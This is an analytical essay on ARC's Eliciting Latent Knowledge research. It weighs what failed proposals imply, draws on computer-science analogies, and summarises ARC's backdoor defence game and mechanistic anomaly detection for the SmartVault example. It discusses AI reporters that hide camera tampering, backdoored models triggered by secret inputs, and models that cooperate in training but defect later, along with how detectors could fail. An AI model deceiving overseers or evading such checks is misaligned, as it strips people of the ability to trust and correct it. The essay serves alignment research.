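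The owner of the SmartVault could do even better by combining the three methods. If each method trains a reporter, and a bad reporter fails by missing tampering, the owner can reject any plan that at least one reporter objects to. In each of the three bad worlds, two reporters are still honest. Ignoring false alarms and the resources needed to run three reporters, this combination works in every world, so three methods that each fail in one world don't even show that the worst-case standard can't be met.

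Combining the three wouldn't help if they all failed in the same world, because the combination would work 95% of the time, the same as each one alone.

The breaker can merge several counterexamples into one world, as ARC did when it asked contest entrants to handle all the existing counterexamples at once. A merged world defeats more methods but is less likely to be real. If it needs three unrelated assumptions that each have a 5% chance of being true, its probability is only about 0.01%. Such a world would be a serious problem under the worst-case standard but would hardly matter to someone who accepts a 1% chance of failure.

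### The forecasts of 2021

Lost games can be evidence about a claim without settling it. The strength of that evidence depends on what people expected before they played.

Christiano's three estimates from 2021 concern different things. In *My research methodology*, he gave a 25–50% chance that researchers can find an alignment strategy for which nobody can tell a plausible failure story. In the ELK report, he gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible, whether or not anyone finds it, and a 25% chance of major progress that would change the outlook within a year. The report's two figures are his alone, since he and his colleagues note that they held different views.

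He doesn't claim much precision. He traces his optimism to "a soup of optimistic intuitions" and says it would be crazy to be confident on that basis. One intuition was that the project had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier, though he allows that much of his progress since then was rediscovering what other people already knew. Another was that modern machine learning runs largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, so alignment might too. The calculation below therefore shows only how far a disappointing year should move somebody who started with his numbers, not whether those numbers were right.

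Let *W* be the claim that worst-case ELK is solvable, with a probability of 50%, and let *M* be major progress within a year, with a probability of 25%. Suppose that such progress can come only if the problem is solvable. Then the chance of progress in a solvable world must be 0.25 / 0.5 = 50%. If the year passes without progress, Bayes' rule gives

P(*W* | no *M*) = (0.5 × 0.5) / 0.75 ≈ 33%.

Let *T* be the claim that the practical version of ELK is tractable, meaning that a reasonable amount of work would produce a method good enough for the systems people expect to build. Suppose, for illustration, that *T* is certain if the worst case is solvable and 60% likely if it isn't. The probability of *T* is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80% before the disappointing year and 0.33 × 1 + 0.67 × 0.6 ≈ 73% after it.

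So a year that removes a third of the hope for a worst-case solution takes only about seven points off the practical version. In general,

change in P(*T*) = [P(*T* | *W*) − P(*T* | not *W*)] × change in P(*W*),

provided that the year is evidence about *T* only through *W*. The table varies one assumption at a time. In every row, the worst case starts with a 50% chance of being solvable.

| Assumption changed | Worst case solvable, after | Practical version tractable, before | Practical version tractable, after |
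|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 80% | 73% |
| Chance of progress is 40% if the worst case is solvable and 10% if not | 40% | 80% | 76% |
| Chance of progress is 25% either way | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| *T* is 90% likely, not certain, if the worst case is solvable | 33% | 75% | 70% |
| *T* is 90% likely if the worst case is unsolvable | 33% | 95% | 93% |
| *T* is 20% likely if the worst case is unsolvable | 33% | 60% | 47% |
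| Four years without progress, each with a 50% chance of it if the worst case is solvable | 6% | 80% | 62% |

The assumption that progress requires a solvable problem is doubtful. When Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were optimistic about 2022, they counted as progress either a step towards solving the problem or a clear understanding of what makes it hard. Researchers could reach that understanding even if the problem has no solution, so a year without progress is weaker evidence against a solution than the basic calculation implies. In the extreme case where the only possible progress was finding out why the problem is unsolvable, a year without progress would *raise* the chance of a solution to 67%. Someone who thinks ARC's later turn to formal explanations counts as progress has no missed forecast to update on.

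But the practical estimate depends most on the chance that the practical version is tractable even if the worst case is not. If that chance is 60%, four bad years in a row leave *T* at 62%, and no number of bad years can push it below 60%. If a researcher lowers that chance from 60% to 50% after the first bad year, *T* falls by another seven points, as much as it fell from the year's failure itself. People who treat the failure of ELK proposals as proof that practical methods are hopeless have in effect set that chance close to zero.

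Playing more rounds in the same way won't produce this figure, because a round ends once someone finds a plausible failure, and nobody has to estimate how common that failure would be. The content of the counterexamples might help, though. If the winning ones describe things real systems are likely to do, a researcher should lower the 60% directly, and the formula above would then understate the damage. If they require increasingly exotic assumptions, the 60% can stay the same or even rise.

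### How much effort the failures represent

In the last row of the table, a solvable problem has an independent 50% chance of progress each year. If the size of the problem is unknown, this treats a year without progress as too much evidence that the problem is unsolvable, because it may be solvable but need far more work than anyone expected.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who researches how to prioritise between problems, suggests a more forgiving model in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. A problem of difficulty *D* stays entirely unsolved until people have spent *D* resources on it, and is then completely solved. He is interested in problems where people don't know the order of magnitude of *D*. As a rough test, no range from some amount to ten times that amount should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

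For such problems he spreads the probability evenly over a logarithmic scale, between a lowest plausible difficulty *L* and a highest plausible difficulty *U*. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches *z* is then

ln(*z* / *L*) / ln(*U* / *L*),

so each doubling of total effort within the range adds the same amount to the chance of success. The formula assumes that the problem is solvable. Cotton-Barratt says in the comments that if it might not be, one can multiply by the probability that it is.

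Suppose that worst-case ELK, if solvable, would take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years (invented bounds), and again start with a 50% chance that it is solvable. Two people working for four years put in 8 researcher-years. If they fail, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 44%, compared with 6% in the table. It falls to 33% after 100 researcher-years of failure, whereas the basic calculation gave that figure after one year.

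The two models differ because Christiano's forecast implied a short timescale. If he was right that a solvable problem would yield major progress within a year half the time, a year without major progress is strong evidence that the problem has no solution. But such a year also counts against his forecast, and someone who concludes that he misjudged the pace has less reason to think the problem is unsolvable.

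A problem can also become less tractable without looking much less solvable. In this example, the next researcher-year has about a 0.7% chance of solving the problem after 8 researcher-years have failed, and about a 0.07% chance after 100 have failed. The chance that the problem is solvable has fallen by only a quarter. Most of the tenfold drop occurs because one more year is a much smaller proportional addition to 100 than to 8. Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, uses a similar model to estimate the benefit of each dollar spent on research, which gives "tractability" a mathematical meaning.

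Few people had worked on ELK directly when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran its contest. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, ARC was then about a year old and consisted of Christiano and Mark Xu. ARC said it had explored only a small fraction of the possible training strategies. The contest brought in 197 proposals, but if each took 25 hours (an invented figure), they would total about two and a half years of one person's work.

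There are reasons to adjust this in both directions. Some relevant thinking came earlier, as many researchers had pointed to similar problems in the decade before the report, though describing a problem isn't the same as trying to solve it. But counting every year since 2021 would exaggerate the effort, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) stopped pursuing most of the report's approaches. The pace of theory has also been uneven, and one researcher at ARC wrote that its progress in 2025 was the fastest they had seen since 2022.

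### Counting similar proposals once

The number of failed proposals can be as misleading as the number of years. Suppose that if worst-case ELK is solvable, each independent proposal has a 1% chance of solving it. If all 197 contest entries were independent, their failure would lower a 50% chance of solvability to 12%. But the entries overlapped heavily, and the Alignment Research Center's write-up sorts about 90% of them into a handful of families by the counterexamples that defeat them. If the entries amount to eight independent attempts, the chance falls only to 48%.

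The reason an attempt fails also matters. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, the economist Wu (2026) models a solver who doesn't know whether an approach is valid or flawed, or whether the problem is easy or hard. A flawed approach never succeeds, while a valid one succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average if the problem is easy. The solver sees only that nothing has worked yet, which could mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

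Let δ be the initial probability that the problem is hard, ν the chance that an approach is valid, and λ the rate at which work on a valid approach succeeds. The chance that one approach has produced nothing after *K* units of work is

S = 1 − ν + ν*e*^(−λ*K*).

Call this S_H if the problem is hard and S_E if it is easy. After *K* units of failed work on each of *N* approaches,

P(hard) = δS_H^*N* / [δS_H^*N* + (1 − δ)S_E^*N*].

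In one of his illustrations, Wu sets δ and ν to 0.5, and λ to 2 for an easy problem and 1 for a hard one. With these values, if eight approaches have each had one unit of work without success, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 82%. After five units each, it falls back to 51%, because the solver is by then almost sure that all eight approaches were flawed, and flawed approaches would have failed however easy the problem was.

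A convincing counterexample shows at once that an approach is flawed, at least by the worst-case standard. So if Wu's model fits ELK, the proposals that ARC refuted most decisively are no evidence that the problem is hard. Proposals that people worked on for a long time without solving the problem or finding a counterexample would be better evidence.

This conclusion depends on Wu's assumption that approaches to hard and easy problems are equally likely to be valid. If approaches to harder problems are less likely to be valid, each refutation is evidence that the problem is hard, as in the 1% calculation above. Refuted proposals are therefore better evidence that solutions are rare than that a good idea would take long to develop.

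Wu also finds that a solver who doesn't know how hard a problem is should sometimes return to an abandoned approach. Failure on a second approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and hence that the first approach was valid. If the solver knows how hard the problem is, the best plan never returns to an abandoned approach. In one of his examples, the solver works on one approach until time 1.06 and another until 2.12, then splits the work between them until 2.25 before looking for a third.

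With the values used above, if one unit of work on the first approach has already failed, a unit of failed work on the second raises the chance that the first is valid only slightly, from 20.1% to 20.8%. The stronger reason to return to the first approach is that looking for a new one has become less attractive.

For ELK, the proposals most worth revisiting are those with the weakest counterexamples, such as penalties on computation time and consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that even some of the simplest approaches had not been thoroughly explored and would probably play a role in a practical attempt.

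### When failures have the same cause

When proposals fail in similar ways, counting the failures gives weaker evidence, but the similarity may reveal an obstacle that every method would face. Several counterexamples in the Alignment Research Center's contest assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than direct translation. This assumption helps defeat both the proposals that reward a reporter for varied answers and those that look for a model of humans inside the reporter.

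Other proposals, such as Sam Marks's, failed instead because the predictor may lack the orderly structure they rely on. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues didn't think anyone had produced a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty, if there was one. So the failures overlap, but they don't yet show that one world defeats every method.

If the failures all came from one shared obstacle, the probability that this obstacle is real would limit how reliable any method could be. If that probability were 30%, no method could have more than a 70% chance of working, and if it were 1%, the limit would be 99%. Someone judging the practical version of the problem could then concentrate on estimating one probability instead of dozens.

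When Christiano can't think of a new algorithm, he tries to unify the failure stories into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He hopes to learn which extra facts about the world any working method would have to rely on. A commenter on *My research methodology* compared this with advice from the computer scientist Nancy Lynch, who studies what networks of computers can and can't do. She and her colleagues often switched between looking for an algorithm and trying to prove that none exists whenever they got stuck. She warned against working only on the impossibility proof, because the task may turn out to be possible.

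Researchers may learn more from a long list of broken proposals by asking whether a single assumption would have defeated them all than by counting them. They can then try to design a method that works when that assumption holds. If they succeed, the apparent obstacle was only a feature of the earlier proposals. If they keep failing, they have at least some evidence that the obstacle is universal.

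### One more year of theory or of experiments

Suppose a funder can pay for either one more year of worst-case theory or one year of experiments on practical methods. Under the basic assumptions, a year without progress lowers the chance of major theoretical progress in the next year from 25% to 17%, a drop of a third. The chance that the practical version is tractable falls by only about a twelfth. If the funder values theory and experiments in proportion to these two chances, respectively, theory loses about 27% of its value relative to experiments.

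This is enough to change the mind of a funder who was close to indifferent. A funder who thought a year of theory was worth twice as much as a year of experiments should still prefer theory, since it is now worth about 1.45 times as much. The decision therefore depends mostly on what the funder believed before the failures.

The comparison leaves out what the funder might learn. The practical estimate depended most on the chance that the practical version is tractable even if the worst case is not, and experiments are a more direct way to revise that chance than theory. Theory can also help if it finds a common obstacle specific enough to estimate how likely it is. Breaking a ninth proposal with an assumption that nobody can assess would teach the funder very little.

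Theory may be most valuable when experiments give disappointing results. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who has returned as ARC's executive director, gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. When a commenter objected that current systems aren't aligned to begin with, he clarified that "break down" means people can't use the methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without it taking over. He also thinks there is a good chance that the methods could work in principle but that developers will implement them too poorly, which is an argument for spending more on practical work.

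Christiano thinks work on how training shapes models is promising, but says the approaches are "very correlated with one another". If very capable models always learn to behave in whatever way training rewards, all of these approaches could fail together. A funder who backs ten of them may therefore have much less protection than they would from ten independent projects. A theoretical project that doesn't depend on how models happen to generalise could be a useful backup.

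He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. His 50% estimate from 2021 answered a different question, whether a solution to ELK exists, and had no deadline. He thinks success would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a lot, and estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower that risk overall from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He believes very few other projects compete with this. He leads the organisation and is recruiting for it, so a funder should want a second opinion on the numbers, but his reasoning doesn't require theory to be likely to succeed.

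He also says there is a significant probability that, if the approach fails, ARC will find out within 6–12 months. That is a good reason to fund one year at a time. In Wu's model, a solver who knows that even a hard problem can eventually be solved never stops looking for new approaches. If "hard" means impossible, only a limited number of new approaches are worth trying. Worst-case ELK may be impossible, so a funder should decide in advance what would justify stopping.

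AI tools may make experiments cheaper, but the easiest experiments to automate are not necessarily those that test whether a reporter is honest about things humans can't check. The alignment science blog of the AI company Anthropic describes reducing alignment failures as a natural task for automated researchers, partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and contrasts it with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge. Theory may be getting cheaper too, since Christiano says that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work.

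For a funder who is almost evenly split between theory and experiments, the failures so far slightly favour experiments, especially those that could change the estimate of how tractable the practical version of the problem is. The case for another year of theory is strongest when the researchers name a result they expect within the year and explain what it would mean not to get it.

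## Checking whether worst-case difficulty reaches ordinary cases

A funder choosing between theory and experiments mostly needs to know how likely practical methods are to work if no worst-case method exists. Computer scientists have long dealt with the gap between worst-case and ordinary difficulty, and Christiano appeals to their field in *My research methodology* when he defends working on the worst case. But the field's record is mixed, since some algorithms have a terrible worst case that almost never arises, while for some problems a random case is about as hard as any.

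### The simplex method

Linear programming means choosing quantities to make a total as large as possible within certain limits, as when a factory decides how much of each product to make from the materials it has. The permitted choices form a flat-sided solid, and if a best choice exists, one normally lies at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, introduced in 1947, moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the total as it goes, until no neighbour is better. The rule for choosing the next corner is called a pivot rule.

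In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a squashed cube in *n* dimensions on which the simplex method with Dantzig's rule visits every corner, taking 2ⁿ − 1 steps. At *n* = 50 that is about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 years at a million steps per second. *Klee-Minty's LP and Upper Bounds for Dantzig's Simplex Method* (2011) gives a simpler version. With two variables, the goal is to maximise *x*₁ + *x*₂, where neither can be negative, *x*₁ ≤ 1 and 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 3. At the starting corner, (0, 0), increasing either variable raises the total equally fast, and the rule breaks the tie by picking *x*₁. The method then passes through (1, 0) and (1, 1) before reaching the best corner, (0, 3). Picking *x*₂ first would have reached (0, 3) in one step.

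Hosseini (2026) argues in *U-Examples* that the cube only misleads a particular rule and isn't a hard problem, since its best corner is next to the starting one. On the same cubes, the number of steps needed by rules that choose at random grows roughly with *n*², reaching thousands at *n* = 50.

Researchers went on to find similar examples against almost every deterministic pivot rule they analysed, and nobody knows whether any pivot rule always finishes in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the problem's size. But in 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid algorithm, which doesn't move from corner to corner, solves every linear program in polynomial time. It has never competed with the simplex method in practice, though the interior-point methods that followed in the 1980s do. So a long run of counterexamples to one family of methods didn't rule out a worst-case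 solution from another, and the simplex method remained the most popular despite its counterexamples. Most ELK proposals also belong to one broad family, which trains a reporter with better data or an added penalty.

### Why the bad cases rarely come up

The simplex method's speed in practice needed an explanation. Averaging over random problems wasn't convincing, because real problems don't look random. Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, proposed a measure between the worst case and the average. Let C(*x*) be the number of steps an algorithm takes on input *x*. For inputs of a given size, the three measures are:

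- worst case: max over *x* of C(*x*)
- average case: E[C(*x*)], with *x* drawn from some distribution
- smoothed: max over *x* of E[C(*x* + σ*g*)]

Here *g* is random noise on the scale of the input, and σ sets its strength. An adversary still picks the problem, but then every number in it changes slightly at random. As σ shrinks to zero, the measure becomes the worst case, and with enough noise it becomes an average case.

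Spielman and Teng proved that, by this measure, one version of the simplex method takes time polynomial in the size of the problem and 1/σ. Intuitively, the method makes little progress when it rounds a very flat corner, and random noise makes such corners unlikely, so a bad case has to be arranged precisely.

For *d* quantities, *m* limits and noise σ, the first bound on the number of steps grew as σ⁻³⁰*d*⁵⁵*m*⁸⁶, so halving the noise multiplied it by about a billion. Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, reduced its main term to σ^(−1/2)*d*^(11/4)log(*m*)^(7/4), which grows by only about 40% when the noise halves. They also proved that no simplex method can depend much less on the noise. In practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem.

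Bach, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, doubt that smoothed analysis explains the simplex method's success. In most real problems, fewer than 0.1% of the entries are non-zero, but smoothed analysis adds noise to every entry, including the zeros. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, a version of Klee and Minty's cube still takes exponentially many steps under a well-known pivot rule. Software makers also advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible, which is odd advice if noise makes the method fast. The researchers instead studied features of real simplex software, including its tolerance for small constraint violations, and proved a polynomial bound for a version of the method with those features.

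So the explanation is still in dispute more than fifty years after the cube. Users could rely on the method anyway because they had run it on real problems, and a run that takes too long is obvious. A reporter's failure may not be obvious. If it wrongly answers that the diamond is safe, the owner sees the same "yes" as when the diamond is safe, so years of seemingly correct answers would be much weaker evidence that the reporter works.

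Researchers could still apply the same test to ARC's counterexamples by making small random changes to the predictor and checking whether training still produces the bad reporter. The counterexample with a very large predictor probably holds, since small changes won't make direct translation simpler than human simulation if it starts out a hundred times more complex. The counterexample in which the reporter memorises its predictor looks more fragile, because it relies on the predictor having a short description, and independent noise in ten billion parameters has no short description. But the reporter could ignore the noise and check only the predictor's overall pattern, so researchers would have to work out whether the counterexample still holds. As with the simplex method, the result would mean little if real predictors don't vary in the way the noise does.

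### Agreement between computers

Suppose several computers have to agree on whether to record a payment. Each starts with a yes or a no and exchanges messages with the others, and all those still running must reach the same decision. In an asynchronous network, a message can take any length of time to arrive, so a computer that hears nothing from another can't tell whether the other has crashed or is slow.

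Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic procedure can guarantee a decision in such a network if even one computer may crash. They showed that the computers can start in a position from which either decision is possible, and that some order of message delivery keeps them undecided forever. A cleverer rule can avoid the difficulty in Klee and Minty's cube but not this one, because the proof covers every deterministic procedure.

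Yet databases reach this kind of agreement all the time, because their designers drop one of the theorem's assumptions. Randomised methods, which Michael Ben-Or introduced in 1983, drop determinism by having the computers toss coins when they are stuck. In a simplified version, three computers finish as soon as their coins all match, which happens in a quarter of rounds. The chance that they are still undecided after 50 rounds is 0.75⁵⁰, or less than one in a million. They could still remain undecided forever, but the probability of that is zero.

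Partially synchronous methods, which Cynthia Dwork, Lynch and Larry Stockmeyer described in 1988, keep the procedure deterministic but rule out unlimited delays. They assume that after some point, which nobody needs to know in advance, messages arrive within a fixed time. Before that point the computers may make no progress, but they never reach conflicting decisions.

The impossibility result was correct, but its only practical effect was a small risk of delay. It also helped designers by showing them exactly what they had to give up. ARC's counterexamples would be useful in the same way if they depended on an assumption that developers could drop without losing too much. But both of these methods preserve the most important property, that the computers never disagree, by accepting possible delays. For a reporter, the most important property is honesty, and it isn't obvious what a builder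 could give up to preserve it.

### When a random case is as hard as the worst

For some problems, ordinary inputs are just as hard as the worst case, so avoiding unusual inputs doesn't help. A worst-case to average-case reduction proves this by turning any instance of the problem into random instances whose answers solve the original.

A small example uses powers of 2, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The remainders run 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6, 1 and then repeat. Suppose someone needs the exponent *x* that gives 9, and their program happens to fail on 9:

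1. They pick a random exponent, say 7, which gives the remainder 7.
2. They multiply: 9 × 7 = 63, which leaves 8.
3. They run the program on 8, and it returns the exponent 3.
4. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, which repeat every 10, so *x* + 7 must match 3. Therefore *x* = 6, and 2⁶ = 64 does leave 9.

The random exponent makes the new problem equally likely to be any of the ten. A program that solves 1% of cases would therefore solve any chosen case after about 100 attempts on average, since its user can check each answer. This means no case can be much harder than the rest. No one has published a fast way to solve these problems on ordinary computers when the numbers are hundreds of digits long, and cryptographers rely on that.

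In 1996, Miklós Ajtai found a more surprising kind of reduction, from worst-case lattice problems to random ones. A lattice is the set of points you can reach by adding whole-number multiples of a few given arrows. In hundreds of dimensions, finding an unusually short arrow between two of its points appears to be very hard. Ajtai described a way to generate random problems such that anyone with an efficient program for a reasonable share of them could also solve certain approximate lattice problems on *every* lattice. So if those approximate problems are too hard for all efficient programs on even one family of lattices, the random problems are too. Nobody has proved that such a family exists, but cryptographers value the result because they need randomly generated keys to be hard to break.

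For ELK, an instance would be a predictor paired with a human way of understanding the world, and solving it would mean finding the direct translator. A reduction would have to turn the breaker's worst predictor into predictors like the ones companies train, then combine honest reporters for those into an honest reporter for the worst one. Neither the ELK report nor ARC's write-up of the contest contains such a reduction, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one yet. The trick with powers works because every disguised problem is another problem of the same kind, and its user knows exactly how likely each one is. Researchers have no comparable description of the predictors that training tends to produce.

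ARC's counterexamples therefore don't formally imply that ordinary predictors are hard to translate. They may still be hard, since many problems are hard on typical inputs even though no one has found a reduction, but evidence either way has to come from somewhere else.

### Who picks the case

The rarity of bad cases matters less when something is searching for them. Suppose a reporter's only error is to miss tampering in 1 plan out of 10,000. It will then be wrong about roughly 100 plans in a million, and the owner's risk depends on how the SmartVault chooses among the million. For illustration, the table assumes that the owner approves those 100 plans and 900 plans without tampering.

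| How the vault chooses | Chance of a plan that loses the diamond |
|---|---|
| At random from all million plans | 0.01% |
| At random from the 1,000 approved plans | 10% |
| The approved plan with the best-looking footage, if fakes look no better than honest results | 10% |
| The same, if the best fake looks better than any honest result | 100% |

Christiano's first example in *My research methodology* resembles the last row, because footage from hacked cameras can look much better than any future the planner could bring about. He thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, though it might take a long time.

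A reporter's accuracy on typical plans is therefore a poor guide to how it will do when a planner searches through many plans. If the reporter's mistakes are independent, a 99% chance that none of a million plans fools it requires an error rate of about 1 in 100 million. For a billion plans, the required rate is about 1 in 100 billion. A planner that improves promising plans step by step may find one that fools the reporter after trying far fewer.

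Training doesn't search for harm in this way, as Shlegeris argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. If one training run in 10,000 would produce a human simulator, developers who train a single reporter have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting one.

But training could still usually produce a human simulator, because it fits mistaken labels better. Developers can also create a harmful search by accident. If they train 1,000 reporters and keep the one whose answers please the raters most, they repeat the vault's mistake when choosing a reporter.

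### A game with a random trigger

ARC later published a game in which it is completely clear who picks what. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study backdoors, which are changes that make a model behave differently on a secret trigger and normally almost everywhere else. An attacker plays against a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers 0 or 1 to each input, from a fixed class of functions.
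2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must differ from *f* on the trigger but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can read the function's full description and see its answers on random inputs.

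Defence is possible because the attacker must choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class is a lock that opens for exactly one of 2ⁿ codes. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could choose the lock that the trigger opens, then replace it with a lock that some other random code opens. Whichever pair the defender received, they would almost always see a random lock and a code that doesn't open it, so they could only guess.

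In the real game, the attacker must commit to a lock before seeing the random trigger. The trigger almost certainly doesn't open that lock, so the attacker can change the answer on the trigger only by switching to the one lock the trigger opens. A defender who sees a code that fits its lock should therefore suspect a backdoor, because with 20-bit codes an ordinary random code fits only about once in a million times.

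The general result uses the VC dimension *d* of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. A defender with unlimited computing power can succeed with probability close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. To predict what *f* would have answered on the suspicious input, the defender learns a function from a sample small enough that it probably contains no altered inputs, and uses that function to make a prediction. The defender repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. With *d* = 100 and ε at one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives a failure rate of about 0.15% with enough votes.

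This strategy can take exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also ask what a fast defender can do:

- If a computer can efficiently learn the class from examples, a defender can efficiently protect it.
- The reverse fails, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared table of random answers. There, some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn.
- Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defender can protect the class of all reasonably small circuits. The attacker can scramble *f*\* so thoroughly that telling the two cases apart would mean breaking the cryptography.
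- Small decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are very easy to defend when all inputs are equally likely.

The defence for decision trees uses only the number of tests an input goes through before it reaches an answer. A random input reaches a given answer 30 tests deep with probability 2⁻³⁰, so in a tree with 1,000 possible answers it gets that deep less than once in a million times. A backdoor that affects very few inputs has to involve such a deep answer in either the original tree or the altered one. Since the trigger is random, the deep answer is probably in the altered tree. The defender can therefore reject any input that goes too deep, without learning anything about the rest of the tree.

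Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the function computes its answer, not just the answer itself. They don't yet have many examples. A colleague found a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives ordinary-looking inputs, which defeats the obvious way of extending the idea.

They studied backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and stops when the cues of training are missing, but they note the analogy's limits. The inputs on which such a model misbehaves need not be random. Its bad behaviour would come from the training data and the model's design, so a defence that relies on more learning might reproduce the same fault. Similarly, the vault's planner picks a plan after the reporter is in place, and nothing makes that choice random. However, real developers have an advantage over the game's defender because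 they can inspect the whole training process. In the scrambled-circuit proof, a defender who knew the secret key the attacker started from could easily find the trigger.

According to an appendix to the paper, a defender who can't guarantee success against every *f* can still check how well one of the methods works on the particular function they have received. For ELK, this would mean checking whether the particular predictor is hard to translate, without needing to know how common hard predictors are.

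### Questions to ask about a counterexample

These questions help decide whether a difficulty that someone found in the worst case will also appear in ordinary ones:

1. Does the counterexample defeat one method or every method that meets some stated conditions? If it defeats only one, try the same case with a different method before concluding anything about the problem.
2. Does it survive small random changes, and do real cases vary in that way? A failure that needs a precise arrangement is less worrying if real variation would disturb it.
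3. Which assumption does it rest on, and what would it cost to drop? For many of the ELK contest entries, the first one to examine is that simulating a human is much simpler than direct translation.
4. Can anyone turn the worst case into ordinary ones? If so, ordinary cases are hard too. If not, someone has to measure them.
5. Who or what picks the case, and does it choose after seeing the method? A search over many cases can make a rare failure the expected result.
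6. Would anyone notice the failure in time to stop using the method? If not, a good record in use counts for little.
7. Can developers test the system they actually have? If they can, they may not need to know how a typical system behaves.

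## Reformulating the problem when every proposal fails

ARC's research since 2022 has moved towards the last of these questions, whether developers can test the system they have. Its researchers stopped asking what kind of reporter tends to result from training and began trying to analyse a particular network from its weights. This built on an idea the ELK report had left unfinished, examining *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. To do that, they needed a mathematical definition of a reason.

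### Estimates that later arguments can revise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first attempted a definition in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), a paper about heuristic explanations. ARC described the subject as an open problem then central to its approach to ELK. A heuristic explanation works step by step from how something is built, as a proof does, but it can turn out to be wrong, and a better argument can then correct it. The basic step is to treat two quantities as independent until somebody points out a connection.

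Suppose a circuit receives three random bits, *a*, *b* and *c*. It outputs 1 if *a* and *b* are both 1 and at least one of *a* and *c* is 1. The first condition holds a quarter of the time, and the second holds three quarters of the time. If we assume the conditions are independent, we estimate that the circuit outputs 1 in 3/16 of cases, or about 19%. But both conditions depend on *a*, and whenever the first holds, the second does too. Taking this into account raises the estimate to 25%, which is exact.

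Mathematicians reason in the same way about questions they can't settle. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If a number's being prime had no bearing on whether the number two above it is prime, both would be prime about 5.2 times in a thousand. But a prime that large is odd, so the number two above it is also odd, which doubles the estimate to 10.5 in a thousand. Allowing for divisibility by 3 lowers it to 7.9, and larger divisors lower it to about 6.9. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, but mathematicians generally accept the heuristic argument that there are.

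The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from around the end of 2022, turned this into a plan for ELK. Researchers would define explanations formally, find sufficiently specific explanations for a model's important behaviours, and check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a particular explanation. ARC expected significant progress over the next six months and had some intuition for why the definition and the check should be possible. It had no simple story about why finding explanations should be tractable, and saw that as the main technical risk.

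### The right footage for the wrong reason

Checking whether a behaviour has its usual cause is called mechanistic anomaly detection. In the SmartVault, it would go roughly like this:

1. The developers collect plans that are simple enough for people to follow and involve no tampering with the cameras.
2. They search the predictor's internal computation for an explanation of how it comes to forecast a diamond in these cases.
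3. The planner proposes a plan that nobody can follow, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond.
4. The developers check whether the explanation from step 2 accounts for this forecast too. If it doesn't, the detector flags the plan and the owner rejects it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vault has three cameras and each shows a diamond in 90% of the forecasts for simple plans. The cameras always agree, so all three show a diamond in 90% of forecasts, rather than the 73% or so (0.9³) expected if they were independent. The developers find that a single internal value, *d*, determines what all three cameras show in the forecasts. They don't need to know that *d* tracks the diamond's location.

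Now a thief takes the diamond and feeds false images to all three cameras. The predictor sets *d* to "absent" but still forecasts that all three cameras will show the diamond. In every simple plan, "absent" led to three images of an empty pedestal. Something other than the usual cause must have produced the diamond images, so the detector flags the plan.

Nobody has to translate *d* into human terms or train a reporter, so there is no human simulator to rule out. Unfamiliar concepts inside the predictor would not be a problem as long as the developers could find the explanation.

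However, the explanation has to be specific. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, David Matolcsi (2025), a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, points out that people often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, he expects food in a shop because competent employees have the job of stocking the shelves. But "a competent AI wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or hacks the cameras. Matolcsi never saw how ARC would distinguish acceptable goal-based explanations from unacceptable ones.

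The detector could also raise false alarms. If the AI repairs a broken camera with a backup circuit it has never used before, the footage arises in a new way even though the diamond is safe. The owner could reject every flagged plan, but the vault might then lose too many good plans to remain competitive. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi counted false alarms among the biggest objections.

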